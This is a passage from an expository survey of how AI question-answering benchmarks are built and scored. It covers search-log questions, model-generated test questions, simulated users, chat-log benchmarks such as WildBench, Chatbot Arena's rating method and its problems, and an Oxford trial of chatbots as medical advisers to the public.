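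On average, accuracy was 24 points higher under human judgment than under exact match. The effect was largest for InstructGPT, a forerunner of today's chat assistants, which rose from 12.6% to 71.4%. Exact match had marked many of its correct answers wrong because it tended to reply in long statements that didn't match any reference answer. With 64 worked examples, it rose from 33.9% to 75.8% and overtook EMDR², which had led under exact match and now had 73.1%. With 301 questions, each figure has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the new order at the top is uncertain, but the gain of nearly 60 points is clearly real.

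*NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (2021) examined 50 questions where people had accepted an answer that the answer key rejected. More than half of the rejected answers meant the same as a reference answer. A fifth of the rejections were due to an ambiguous reference to a person, thing or event in the question, and between 2% and 6% were due to a wrong reference answer.

### Answers that go out of date

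Some reference answers go out of date as the world changes. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) identified the questions in five benchmarks whose answers change over time and compared the reference answers with current ones found on the web. For Natural Questions, 24.19% of the time-sensitive references were out of date by July 2025. GPT-4o mini lost credit for a current answer on 24.06% of these questions, and Llama 3.1 8B on 11.40%.

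These numbers describe only the time-sensitive questions, so the out-of-date share of the whole set is smaller. Taken literally, they also imply that GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, knew the new answer in almost every case where the old one had expired, which is hard to believe. The same model had extracted the "current" answers from the web pages, which may have helped it to match them. The figure for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, is odder still, at 63.78% out of date, because random answers would disagree with the key only about half the time. Some of the measured ageing probably comes from mismatched wording or faulty retrieval. Jiang and colleagues put the accuracy of their retrieval at 89.52%.

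The original form of Natural Questions holds up better over time than the open version because the system reads the same old article that the annotator read, so its answer may be out of date but still matches the key. The web pages a benchmark draws on can also disappear. When the MS MARCO team went back for the full documents its passages came from, about 300,000 were no longer in Bing's index.

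### Privacy

In August 2006 AOL published about 20 million queries from some 650,000 users for research, with users' names replaced by numbers. Reporters at the *New York Times* soon identified one of the users, a widow in Georgia, from her searches. AOL withdrew the files, but copies had already spread. The episode is the usual explanation for why search companies seldom release raw logs.

Privacy also helps to explain why Google released Natural Questions as anonymised, aggregated queries, detached from whoever typed them and from whatever they typed next. A query that several people issued is unlikely to identify any of them, so the several-users rule presumably protects privacy as well as removing oddities. Search-box suggestions avoid the privacy problem because anyone can see them. Releasing queries separately makes the data less realistic, because a sequence of searches by one person,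 like the one that identified the AOL user, would show how people rephrase a question when the first attempt fails.

### Should a benchmark use naturally occurring questions at all?

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, grant that questions taken from search logs are appealing because they save effort and reduce the risk that a designer leaves out something important. They object that a log records the use of one product, so its questions are limited by what users think that product can answer. They also object that in tests built from ordinary text, knowledge of facts can outweigh the language skills that a researcher wants to measure.

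Rogers and colleagues observe that people don't ask search engines complex questions because they don't expect useful answers. Wolfson and colleagues sampled 200 questions from Natural Questions and used GPT-4o to break them into steps. The questions needed an average of 1.1 steps and one Wikipedia page, compared with 5.0 steps and dozens of pages in MoNaCo. Natural Questions' eight-word minimum was meant to select complex questions, but it mostly selected wordy, simple ones.

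How much this matters depends on what the score is for. Bowman and Dahl want to measure language understanding in general, and a sample shaped by one product is poorly suited to that. Forecasting how well a search engine will serve its users requires the questions those users ask, including questions shaped by their low expectations.

The forecast becomes outdated when the product improves and people begin to ask for more. *Is This It?* (2024), which deals with assistants that help people in a physical setting, proposes putting a working system in front of users, collecting the questions that arise, training better models on them, and returning those models to the same application, where new questions will appear. This would loosen the limit that Bowman and Dahl describe, though each round would still reflect what users believed about the system at the time.

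### Use and scores in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use these sets heavily, now mostly to test what language models know. Jiang and colleagues found that Natural Questions gathered more than 1,000 citations in 2024. Newer benchmarks also reuse its questions. Su and Cardie tested ten models on one such benchmark, and the models missed about a third of even the unambiguous questions when given Wikipedia passages to read.

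Scores on the open version have risen a long way. *Unsupervised Natural Question Answering with a Small Model* (2019) cites 4.1% for GPT-2 under exact match. FiD reached 51.4% the following year, and InstructGPT reached about 76% in 2023 when people judged the answers. The strongest models of 2026 are far more capable and would almost certainly score higher, but a score on this set is now a poor measure of their ability. The questions and answers have been public since 2019, so a model may have been trained on them, and many of the remaining errors probably come from ambiguous questions, outdated facts and reference answers that were wrong from the start.

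## Questions and users simulated by language models

A company that wants to test an assistant on its own manuals usually has no search log to take questions from, and paying people to write them is slow and expensive. Many benchmark builders now have a language model write the questions instead. A model can work from any document, whereas someone has to write a template for each kind of fact. A new test made this way can cost a few dollars.

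### From a document to a test

Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues (2025), in *YourBench*, describe an open-source tool with a typical pipeline:

1. *Split.* A program converts each document to plain text and cuts it into passages. It cuts where the meaning of neighbouring sentences changes sharply, or where a passage reaches its maximum length. It also joins some passages at random, to get questions that draw on more than one.
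2. *Generate.* Several language models receive a passage, a summary of the whole document, and instructions about the type and difficulty of question. They return questions with answers, and must copy out the words of the passage that support each answer.
3. *Filter.* A program compares the copied words with the passage and discards the question if they don't match closely enough.
4. *Deduplicate.* Another program groups questions that mean nearly the same thing and keeps one from each group. A question from a large group counts for more in the final score.

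The last step gives more weight to questions that several models generated. This resembles a search log, where popular questions appear often, but the number of models that generate a question is weak evidence of how many people want the answer.

Twenty trained annotators checked 2,000 of the generated questions and found about 85% valid. A valid question had to be clear, sensible and answerable from the passage alone, but annotators were not required to judge whether a person would ask it.

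### One sentence about the Amazon

*Generating Diverse Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation with DataMorgana* (Filice, Karnin and colleagues, 2025) shows two ways to ask for the same fact, using a passage that gives the Amazon River's average discharge as about 215,000–230,000 cubic metres per second. Seven of the nine words in "what is the average discharge of the Amazon river" occur in the passage, compared with two of the seven in "How much water run through the Amazon?"

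A model given a passage tends to write questions that reuse the passage's wording, much as SQuAD's crowdworkers did. For example, it might ask about a river's "discharge" because the passage uses that word, though few people who wondered about the size of the river would think of it.

The questions have a single answer mostly because of the filter. A student might want to know why the Amazon carries so much water, and a tourist might want to know whether the current is dangerous. The sentence answers neither question, so a model that follows its instructions won't write them, and the filter should remove them if it does. Even "How much water runs through the Amazon?" doesn't specify a stretch of the river or a season, but the benchmark accepts only one range because the passage gives only one.

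Benchmark builders can have a language model write unanswerable questions, but these are hard to check. Filice and colleagues left them out when they re-implemented another question generator, because nobody can be sure that a large document collection doesn't contain the answer.

### Asking for variety

A fixed prompt produces questions that sound alike. When Filice and colleagues used one to have Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 2,019 questions about medical articles on COVID-19, most began with "What are", "How do" or a similar phrase. Their tool, DataMorgana, varies the prompt. The benchmark builder describes types of user in ordinary words, such as a patient or a public health official, along with types of question, and sets how often each should occur. For each question, the program draws a combination of types, picks a document, asks the model for three candidate questions and filters them.

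The results include "death rate 1918 influenza young adults", which resembles a search query, and "I live in a tropical area. When do most flu cases happen?" To measure the gain in variety, Filice and colleagues reduced the first five words of each question to their parts of speech and counted the distinct patterns. The fixed prompt produced 573 patterns, two other generators produced 859 and 933, and DataMorgana produced 1,248.

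DataMorgana's questions varied more in wording than those from a fixed prompt, almost entirely because it specified types of question. With the fixed prompt, 92% of the questions shared a four-word phrase with another question, compared with 37% with DataMorgana. Removing the types of user raised the figure only to 40%, but removing the types of question raised it to 91%. Telling a model to write as a patient evidently changes its wording much less than telling it to write a search query of under seven words.

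DataMorgana's questions also had more varied openings than the ones people had written about the same articles. Filice and colleagues don't see this as a flaw in their tool, because the people were volunteers asked to create a dataset and had no use for the answers. That reasoning applies only to the medical set, since they also compared DataMorgana with real Google queries from Natural Questions. The generated questions repeated four-word phrases less often than the real queries (14% against 36%), but the real queries differed more from one another in meaning. A generator can therefore vary its wording more than real users do and still cover a narrower range of needs.

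The mix of users and questions is still the benchmark builder's guess. Filice and colleagues measured only how varied the questions were, so their experiments don't show whether the extra variety changes any system's score.

### The right order and the right score

A generated test can rank systems in the same order as real questions would without giving them the same scores. The correct order is enough for someone choosing between two assistants, but a hospital deciding whether either is good enough to use needs accurate scores.

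The best-known evidence on ranking models with generated questions comes from YourBench. Shashidhar and colleagues took seven subjects from the exam benchmark MMLU, including astronomy and anatomy, and generated new multiple-choice questions from a few Wikipedia pages on each, for less than $15 in total. Averaged over the subjects, the models ranked in exactly the same order as on the original questions, but they scored lower on the generated ones.

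The perfect ranking is based on seven averages, although eight models took part, and almost any sensible test will rank models correctly if they differ widely in ability. Across the 56 pairs of a model and a subject, the rank correlation between the two tests was only 0.30. Some of that disagreement may come from subjects becoming harder by different amounts, which would not change the order of models within a subject. But most people would use such a tool on one subject, their own, so the weaker result is more relevant. MMLU also consists of exam questions, so the experiment shows that one set of probing questions can stand in for another, but does not show that it can stand in for what users ask.

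Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) got a less encouraging result in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* They had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests made by crowd workers. DROP questions require counting and arithmetic over a paragraph, and CondaQA questions are about the consequences of negated statements. In one CondaQA passage, a fire destroys nearly everything a man named Parsons owns except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could use his guitar afterwards.

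The instructions written for crowd workers produced poor questions when used as prompts, so Gill and colleagues revised the prompts over several rounds. In the final version, the model wrote eight questions per passage, and they kept the first one that passed a series of checks. One of the researchers judged 73% of the CondaQA questions and 89% of the DROP questions valid.

Sixteen language-processing researchers then compared generated questions with the originals without knowing which were which. They accepted 20 of 31 generated CondaQA questions and 18 of the human-written ones. For DROP, the counts were 26 and 25 out of 32. These differences of one or two questions suggest that the researchers found the two kinds equally good.

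The generated and human-written questions differed greatly in difficulty for the models. All seven models scored higher on the generated version of DROP, and most did on CondaQA. But Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher on the human-written CondaQA, so the ranking of the models also changed. Experienced researchers evidently can't tell how hard a question is for a model by reading it.

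Part of the gap comes from how DROP was made. Its workers could submit only questions that a reading system of the time got wrong, and Gill and colleagues did not screen theirs this way. The original questions are therefore harder partly because of this selection, and their difficulty does not show which version is closer to what people ask. Models also scored higher on GPT-4.1's questions than on a student's in PolyChartQA, the benchmark of multi-chart figures.

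### Shopping queries from a model and from people

*STaRK* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) offers a comparison on questions that are closer to real use. It provides three collections to search, covering Amazon products, academic papers and biomedical facts. To make a product query, a program picks an item, such as a tricycle by the brand Radio Flyer, and a language model lists appealing properties from its description and reviews. Two models then turn the brand and the properties into a request, and other models check which items besides the original also fit. Product queries therefore have 18 right answers on average.

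Wu and colleagues also had 31 people write 263 queries. Some used expressions that the models hadn't produced, such as "this sneaky bone-killing culprit" for a disease. The table shows how often the first result was correct for keyword search (BM25) and for two methods that use ada-002, an OpenAI model that turns text into numbers so that a program can compare meanings. One method represents each document as a whole, and the other represents it in pieces.

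| Collection | Queries | Keyword search (%) | Meaning, whole document (%) | Meaning, in pieces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Generated | 44.9 | 39.2 | 40.1 |
| Products | Human-written | 27.2 | 39.5 | 46.9 |
| Papers | Generated | 25.9 | 29.1 | 25.9 |
| Papers | Human-written | 32.1 | 28.6 | 23.8 |
| Biomedicine | Generated | 12.8 | 12.6 | 15.1 |
| Biomedicine | Human-written | 22.5 | 17.4 | 24.5 |

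The product results seem to repeat the SQuAD result. Keyword search wins on queries that a model wrote from the product's own text, but loses badly on queries that people wrote. A shop that relied on the generated queries would have chosen the wrong method.

This explanation doesn't fit the other two collections. For papers, keyword search trails one of the other methods on generated queries but beats both on human ones. In biomedicine, it scores almost ten points higher when people write the queries. Perhaps a person looking for a paper types the author's name and the technical term, which keyword search handles well. The human sets are also small, with 81 to 98 queries each, so each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The product result comes from a difference of ten queries.

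Wu and colleagues conclude that most models score higher on the human queries. By the measure in the table, that is true in biomedicine, where seven of the ten methods they ran on the full sets scored higher, but only four of the ten did so on products and four on papers. Across the studies, generated questions were harder than the originals for MMLU, easier for DROP, and sometimes harder and sometimes easier in STaRK. The error in scores therefore has no consistent direction, and nobody can correct a generated test by subtracting a fixed number of points.

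### A model that plays the customer

Many real questions follow from an earlier reply, and these are hard to put in a fixed test because a recorded follow-up responds to one system's answer and may make no sense after another's. Researchers address this with a simulated user, a language model instructed to play a person with a goal. It writes the opening message, responds to each reply and decides when to stop.

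In τ-bench, a widely used test of this kind, a simulated airline or shop customer wants something done, such as booking a flight. The system being tested can look up and change records. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, kept the 165 tasks and the system, GPT-5.2, but replaced the simulated customer with 451 people. They then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators.

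They combined six comparisons into an index from 0 to 100. Four concern behaviour: style, how much information the customer gives at once, how the customer expresses doubt, and how the customer reacts when things go wrong. The other two compare how often the system succeeds and how the customer rates it afterwards. For each behaviour, the score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the simulator's rate and H is the human rate. For example, 29.0% of people's messages were short, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives 100 × 2 × 1 / 30, or about 7. Equal rates would give 100.

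| Customer | Style | Information | Doubt | Reaction to trouble | Whole index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 73.5 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 62.0 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 46.9 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of the 31 models. Style accounts for the largest part of its shortfall. Simulated customers write at length and are more polite than people. Of GPT-4o's messages, 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's. Simulated customers also tend to give their name, email address and order number at once, where a person might just ask for help with a return. They mostly try another approach in situations where real customers sometimes lose their temper.

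Cooperative simulated customers make the system look better. GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%, so simulation overstated its completion rate by as much as 14 points. Simulators also rated the system more generously than people did. GPT-5.1 rated it as more human-like and answered more often that it would use the system again.

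People's success rate also needs careful interpretation. τ-bench counts a task as done if the final records match a reference, but people thought the task had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that this rule marked as failures. These people were crowd workers playing customers from a written description of what the customer wanted, which de Vries and colleagues would class as scripting. Someone who had really missed a flight might behave even less like the simulators.

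### Compared with real chat logs

Two other studies avoid the role-play by starting from real users' messages. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) took 1,000 conversations from the public chat logs WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, covering 16 subjects from nutrition to job applications. A model summarised the task in each conversation, and seven simulators tried to complete it with GPT-4o mini.

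Real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average, spread over seven messages, while simulators that relied only on instructions wrote between 309 and 2,102 words. These simulators made fewer grammatical errors than real users in nearly every case, expressed joy more often, and praised the assistant far more. In conversations about job applications, real users mostly told the assistant to write or change something, such as a résumé, while the GPT-4o mini simulators asked how to improve one.

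Giving the simulator a detailed persona made it less realistic in some ways. When Liu and colleagues replaced "a human user" in the prompt with a persona suited to the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes, the amount of personal information each model revealed differed even more from what real users reveal. The models presumably mentioned the diagnosis because it was in the prompt, whereas real patients often leave it out.

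Even a simulator that matches users on average might never produce the unusual ones. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested 24 simulators for this fault in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, using 5,000 WildChat conversations each on coding and writing. A language model described how the user behaved in every conversation, for instance whether requests were vague or detailed. A program then sorted the descriptions into 500 groups, and the researchers compared the share of real and simulated conversations in each group.

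They summarised the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the shares are identical:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(c) log [P(c) / M(c)] + ½ Σ Q(c) log [Q(c) / M(c)]

P(c) and Q(c) are the real and simulated shares of group c, and M(c) is their average. The first sum grows when real users show behavior that the simulator rarely produces, and the second grows when the simulator produces behavior that real users rarely show.

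Two sets of real conversations about similar tasks differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing, which indicates how much difference to expect by chance. The simulator closest to real users scored 0.246 on coding (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 0.411 on writing (UserLM). Simulators reproduced the kinds of requests people make fairly well, but were worse at reproducing their style and conversational moves. Combining two simulators with different habits came closer to real users than using either alone.

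More capable models don't necessarily simulate users more realistically. Zhou and colleagues found that, outside the GPT series, a model's general ability did not reliably predict how well it imitated customers. In Mehri and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 8B came closer to real users than the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. Training a model to be a helpful assistant may make it worse at imitating users. In a small trial on writing, a version of Qwen3.5-4B without that training was closer to real users than the version with it.

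### Training on real messages

The obvious way to make simulated users more realistic is to tell the simulator to be brief and less polite. Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026), in *AUTOSIM*, tested how well this works, using conversations from iKAT, a yearly test of conversational search whose relevance judgments come from NIST. They trained a classifier to tell real messages from simulated ones. The classifier's AUC is the probability that it rates a random simulated message as more machine-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

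With an ordinary prompt, the simulator wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users, and the classifier scored 0.88. Asking for about 12 words fixed the length, but neither that nor examples of real messages lowered the score much, and the best prompt left it at about 0.85. Zerhoudi and colleagues then fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on real messages, and the score fell to 0.45. In further rounds, they trained the model on the messages of its own that the classifier rated most human, and the score stayed near 0.5.

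Three people also read pairs of conversations and tried to identify the simulated one. They were right in 28 to 30 of 30 trials with the ordinary simulator, but in only 4 to 11 with the fine-tuned one. Zerhoudi and colleagues take this to mean that people couldn't tell the difference, but guessing would give about 15 correct answers. Someone who is right only 4 times out of 30 is noticing a difference but mistaking the real conversation for the simulated one, so the simulated messages apparently matched the readers' idea of how a human writes better than the real ones did.

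The gain in realism affected the measured level of search quality. The next table shows how much each simulator's queries overestimated that quality on 116 turns from the 2024 conversations. The measure is nDCG, where 1 means that the five best documents came first in the right order.

| Source of the query | Average words | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 28 | 0.136 |
| The same query, cut short | 11 | 0.071 |
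| Prompt asking for short messages | 9 | 0.087 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 12 | 0.014 |

Real users' queries scored only 0.016, so the ordinary simulator made a failing search look nearly ten times better than it was. On the turns where real users found nothing useful, the ordinary simulator's queries still found something 57% of the time, compared with 14% for the fine-tuned simulator's. The test used plain keyword search, which suits long, self-contained messages, so the difference would presumably be smaller with a system that filled in missing context from earlier in the conversation. On 41 turns from 2023, where real users' queries scored higher (0.080), Zerhoudi and colleagues found no clear bias in any simulator.

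The simulator also judges how relevant the search results are. Zerhoudi and colleagues used these judgments to rank 12 search systems, so the ranking didn't depend on how realistic the simulator's messages were. They compared this ranking with one based on NIST's judgments using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of systems that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ was 0.66 for 2023 and 0.91 for both 2024 and 2025. Twelve systems make 66 pairs, so 0.91 means that the rankings agreed on about 63. The rankings still agreed when the simulator had no persona, which suggests that the agreement comes from the model's skill at judging documents. For the six most similar systems in 2023, τ was only 0.33, so the ranking is least reliable when systems are similar.

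Fine-tuned simulators can be less realistic outside the setting they were trained on. UserLM, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on WildChat messages, was the closest to real users on most of Liu and colleagues' measures. But it was worse than GPT-4o mini at ending conversations when real users would, and it missed differences between subjects, such as the sadness people express when they write songs. Liu and colleagues also followed its makers' advice and regenerated any message outside 3 to 25 words, which accounts for some of its realism. Both they and Mehri and colleagues warn that UserLM's training data overlaps with their test conversations, which probably inflates its scores.

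The specialised simulators did badly in τ-bench. HumanLM-opinion, which matched the best general models on Mehri and colleagues' coding test, had the lowest index in Zhou and colleagues' study, and UserLM trailed most general models. A τ-bench customer has to remember an order, a budget and several conditions, and these small models lose track of them. Systems succeeded less often with these simulators than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulators' failure to follow the brief rather than to realism. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5 mini's prompt to correct the known faults, some of its habits moved closer to people's, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a sample of 50 tasks.

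A fine-tuned simulator also imitates the people who wrote its training messages. The "real" users in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data were iKAT's organisers, who wrote the messages for the test, so the simulator learned to sound like people who build search benchmarks. Simulating a bank's customers this way would require training on messages from those customers.

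## Tests built on real conversations and real users

Fine-tuning a simulator requires real messages, and a benchmark builder who has them can also test systems on them directly. Researchers mostly use two public collections, both made by giving people free access to language models and keeping the transcripts.

Zhao, Ren and colleagues collected WildChat by offering GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a public web page to anyone who agreed to have their conversations recorded. They released about a million of the conversations in 2024. LMSYS-Chat-1M, which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues released in 2023, contains another million conversations, between 25 models and users at about 210,000 IP addresses. These users were on a demo page for a model called Vicuna or on Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models.

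These users were unpaid and chose their own questions. But they had sought out a research page, often presumably to see what the models could do. Some typed riddles they already knew the answers to, so even a genuine chat log contains questions meant to test the model.

### Turning a chat log into a benchmark

A log has questions but no reference answers. Liu, Xie and Jiang note in *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* that users' queries are open-ended, varied and dependent on context, which makes reference answers hard to collect at scale. WildBench, which Lin, Deng and colleagues built from WildChat in 2024, uses checklists instead. They chose the tasks in four steps:

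1. They dropped requests shorter than 100 tokens or longer than 3,000, conversations of more than five turns, and anything not in English.
2. They kept one conversation per device and removed requests that closely resembled another.
3. Three language models rated the difficulty of each task from 1 to 5, and the builders dropped those that all three found easy.
4. People reviewed the rest, which left 1,024 tasks.

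WildBench's first filtering step, a minimum of 100 tokens (about 75 English words), changes the sample a great deal. The real users' messages in Liu, Yun and colleagues' comparison with simulators averaged only about 21 words. WildBench keeps real users' wording but excludes most ordinary messages because they are too short, much as Natural Questions excludes most searches.

Language models then wrote a checklist of five to ten questions for each task. If somebody asks for a week of cheap dinners without nuts, one question might be whether every recipe avoids nuts. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, reads the request, the reply and the checklist, notes the reply's strengths and weaknesses, and scores it from 1 to 10.

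For a second score, the judge compares the reply with one from a baseline model and rates it much better (1 point), slightly better (½), equal (0), slightly worse (−½) or much worse (−1). A model that is much better on two tasks out of ten, slightly better on three, equal on one and much worse on four averages (2 + 1.5 − 4)/10 = −0.05, just below the baseline. Because judges tend to favour long replies, a slight win counts as a tie if the winning reply is longer by more than a set number of characters.

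This second score correlated at 0.98 with the ratings that the strongest models earned from human voters on Chatbot Arena's hard questions. A model judge can evidently reproduce the voters' ordering cheaply, but the agreement doesn't show that either the judge or the voters reward correct answers. The checklists can also miss relevant details, because the models that wrote them saw only the request. If the person with the frosting problem never mentions that the cupcakes are warm, the checklist will probably be about thickening the frosting instead of cooling the cupcakes.

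Companies that run assistants have much larger and more recent logs, and a few now make tests from them. In February 2026 the AI search company Perplexity released DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks in ten fields, including law, medicine and finance. The tasks began as requests to the company's Deep Research product, which searches the web in many steps and writes a report. Perplexity removed details that could identify users, kept requests that were open-ended and complex but could still be graded objectively, and expanded some of them. A model grades each report for accuracy, depth, presentation and citations, using criteria written for that task.

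DRACO's tasks are based on real users' needs, but after editing, only some of the wording is the users' own. Outsiders can't check how closely the 100 tasks resemble the traffic they came from because the original requests are private. Perplexity also sells one of the systems that the test compares.

### Visitors who ask and vote

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, compares models using visitors' votes, so it needs no reference answers or model judge. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models reply side by side, and the visitor votes for one of them or for a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described the method in 2024, when the site had about 240,000 votes.

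Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected share of votes for A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Suppose A has 1,300 points and B has 1,200. The exponent is −100/400 = −0.25. Since 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, A should win 1/1.56, or 64%, of the votes. A 20-point lead, which is common near the top of the table, corresponds to only 53%.

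At first the site adjusted the two ratings after every vote, as chess federations do after a game. The winner gains K × (1 − P) points and the loser drops by the same number, where P is the winner's expected share and K sets how far one vote can move a rating. With K at 32, a win for B in the example would transfer 32 × 0.64, or about 20 points. Recent votes count for more than old ones, which suits chess players, whose skill changes over time, but not models that stay fixed.

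The site therefore switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same formula but finds the single set of ratings that makes all the recorded votes most probable. With only two models, if A wins 640 of 1,000 votes, its lead is 400 × log₁₀(640/360), or about 100 points.

Arena has one clear advantage over any fixed set as a source of realistic questions. Users keep submitting new ones, so the questions don't go out of date and nobody can memorise the test. Its weaknesses are mostly in who votes and how they vote.

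Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who like trying out new models. Such people may ask more about programming and puzzles than the public does. The site can report separate ratings for programming, hard questions or a particular language, which helps readers whose needs match one of those categories, but these ratings still come only from people who visit the site.

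People who ask a question because they don't know the answer ask realistic questions, but they are poor judges of the replies because they can't easily tell which of two confident answers is true. Chiang and colleagues asked experts to check a sample of votes, and the experts agreed with the visitors in 72–83% of cases. Two experts agreed with each other only slightly more often, so a lot of the disagreement comes from comparisons with no obvious winner. However, the experts could look things up, which ordinary visitors may not bother to do.

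Visitors also respond to presentation. In August 2024 the site's operators began publishing ratings corrected for style. They added terms to the statistical model for differences in length and formatting between two replies, including headings, lists and bold type. They use the votes to estimate how many rating points these features are worth, and the rest of the gap between two language models counts as ability. If long replies beat short ones from equally good models 57% of the time (an invented figure), length would be worth about 49 points. After the correction, GPT-4o mini fell in the table, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The correction can remove only the effects of features the operators measure, and flattery is harder to measure than bold type. It may also remove too much, since a list sometimes makes an answer better.

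In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, published in April 2025, Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that Meta had tested 27 private model variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than 30%. Several of these researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

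Private testing matters because ratings depend partly on chance. If a developer enters 27 equally good variants and chance typically moves each rating 10 points up or down, the highest-rated one will on average score about 20 points above its true level.

Arena's operators replied that any developer could submit models for testing and that they published a score only for the version that the developer released. This rule is meant to prevent developers from quoting the score of a model nobody can use. A developer can still benefit from luck by releasing whichever variant happened to score best, unless the final rating uses only votes cast after that choice. The rule had also failed at least once. That same month, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place with a version tuned for conversation that differed from the one people could download. The downloadable version ranked far lower, and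 the operators tightened their policy.

### What happened when people used the answers

Votes record which reply a person liked, not whether the person then knew what to do. An Oxford study by Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), directly measured whether people knew what to do.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about somebody who falls ill at home, and revised them until they agreed on the right response for each: an ambulance, a hospital emergency department, urgent primary care, a routine appointment or self-care. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might involve. The scenarios included irrelevant details about lifestyle and medical history, so that readers had to work out what mattered.

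Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in Britain each completed up to two scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Participants said which service they needed and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers collected data until each group had 600 responses.

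The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The next table compares how each model performed alone with how often it mentioned a relevant condition in conversation with a participant.

| Model | Relevant condition, alone (%) | Relevant condition, mentioned in the chat (%) | Right level of care, alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 | 48.8 |
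| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 | 55.5 |

People who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher, which implies that it succeeded in a little under half of cases.

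Accuracy in identifying conditions fell from about 95% for the models alone to 69% in conversation, and then to roughly a third in the participants' final answers. The first drop came partly from what people left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts and found that 16 opened with incomplete information, and the participant supplied the missing details later in only seven of them. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one learned that it was an emergency while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

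The second loss was larger. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of those suggestions were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions in the participants' final answers, 38.7% were on the list, so picking one suggestion at random would have worked almost as well.

Part of the first gap may come from the scoring, which gave credit if any named condition was right. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, while a model asked for all the relevant conditions can easily list more, which gives it more chances to match. The comparison with the control group doesn't have this problem, and it reflects worse on the models.

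### Why the usual tests missed it

Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper methods would have predicted these results. For the first, they tested the models on 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The models mostly passed, scoring above 60%. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded on the matching scenario.

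An exam question contains the findings a doctor needs, already selected and in medical language, and one of its options is correct. Participants in the study had to choose which facts to mention and then which of several suggestions to believe, and MedQA tests neither step.

For the second method, GPT-4o played the patient. The researchers gave it the scenario, told it that it had no medical knowledge, and had it consult each of the three models ten times per scenario. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, both well above the human figures. They overstated human performance on conditions by at least 26 points, far more than the 14 points by which simulated customers overstated GPT-5.2's success in τ-bench.

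Simulated patients also failed to show which scenarios people would find hard. In 26 of the 30 model-scenario pairs, all ten simulated runs chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one, whereas people varied. When simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than on another, real participants did only 2 to 3 points better. For naming conditions, the scores of simulated patients and real participants were unrelated. A language model playing a patient takes in the whole scenario and describes the symptoms competently, so telling it to act as if it knew no medicine makes it only slightly less helpful.

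The participants in Bean and colleagues' study weren't ill. They were paid £2.25 to read about somebody else's symptoms. A person with a severe headache can give more detail about it than the written scenario contains, and has a stronger reason to keep asking questions. The models tested date from 2024. Stronger ones are likely to ask better questions and state their advice more clearly, but the study leaves open how much of any gain would reach the user.

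### Other trials with members of the public

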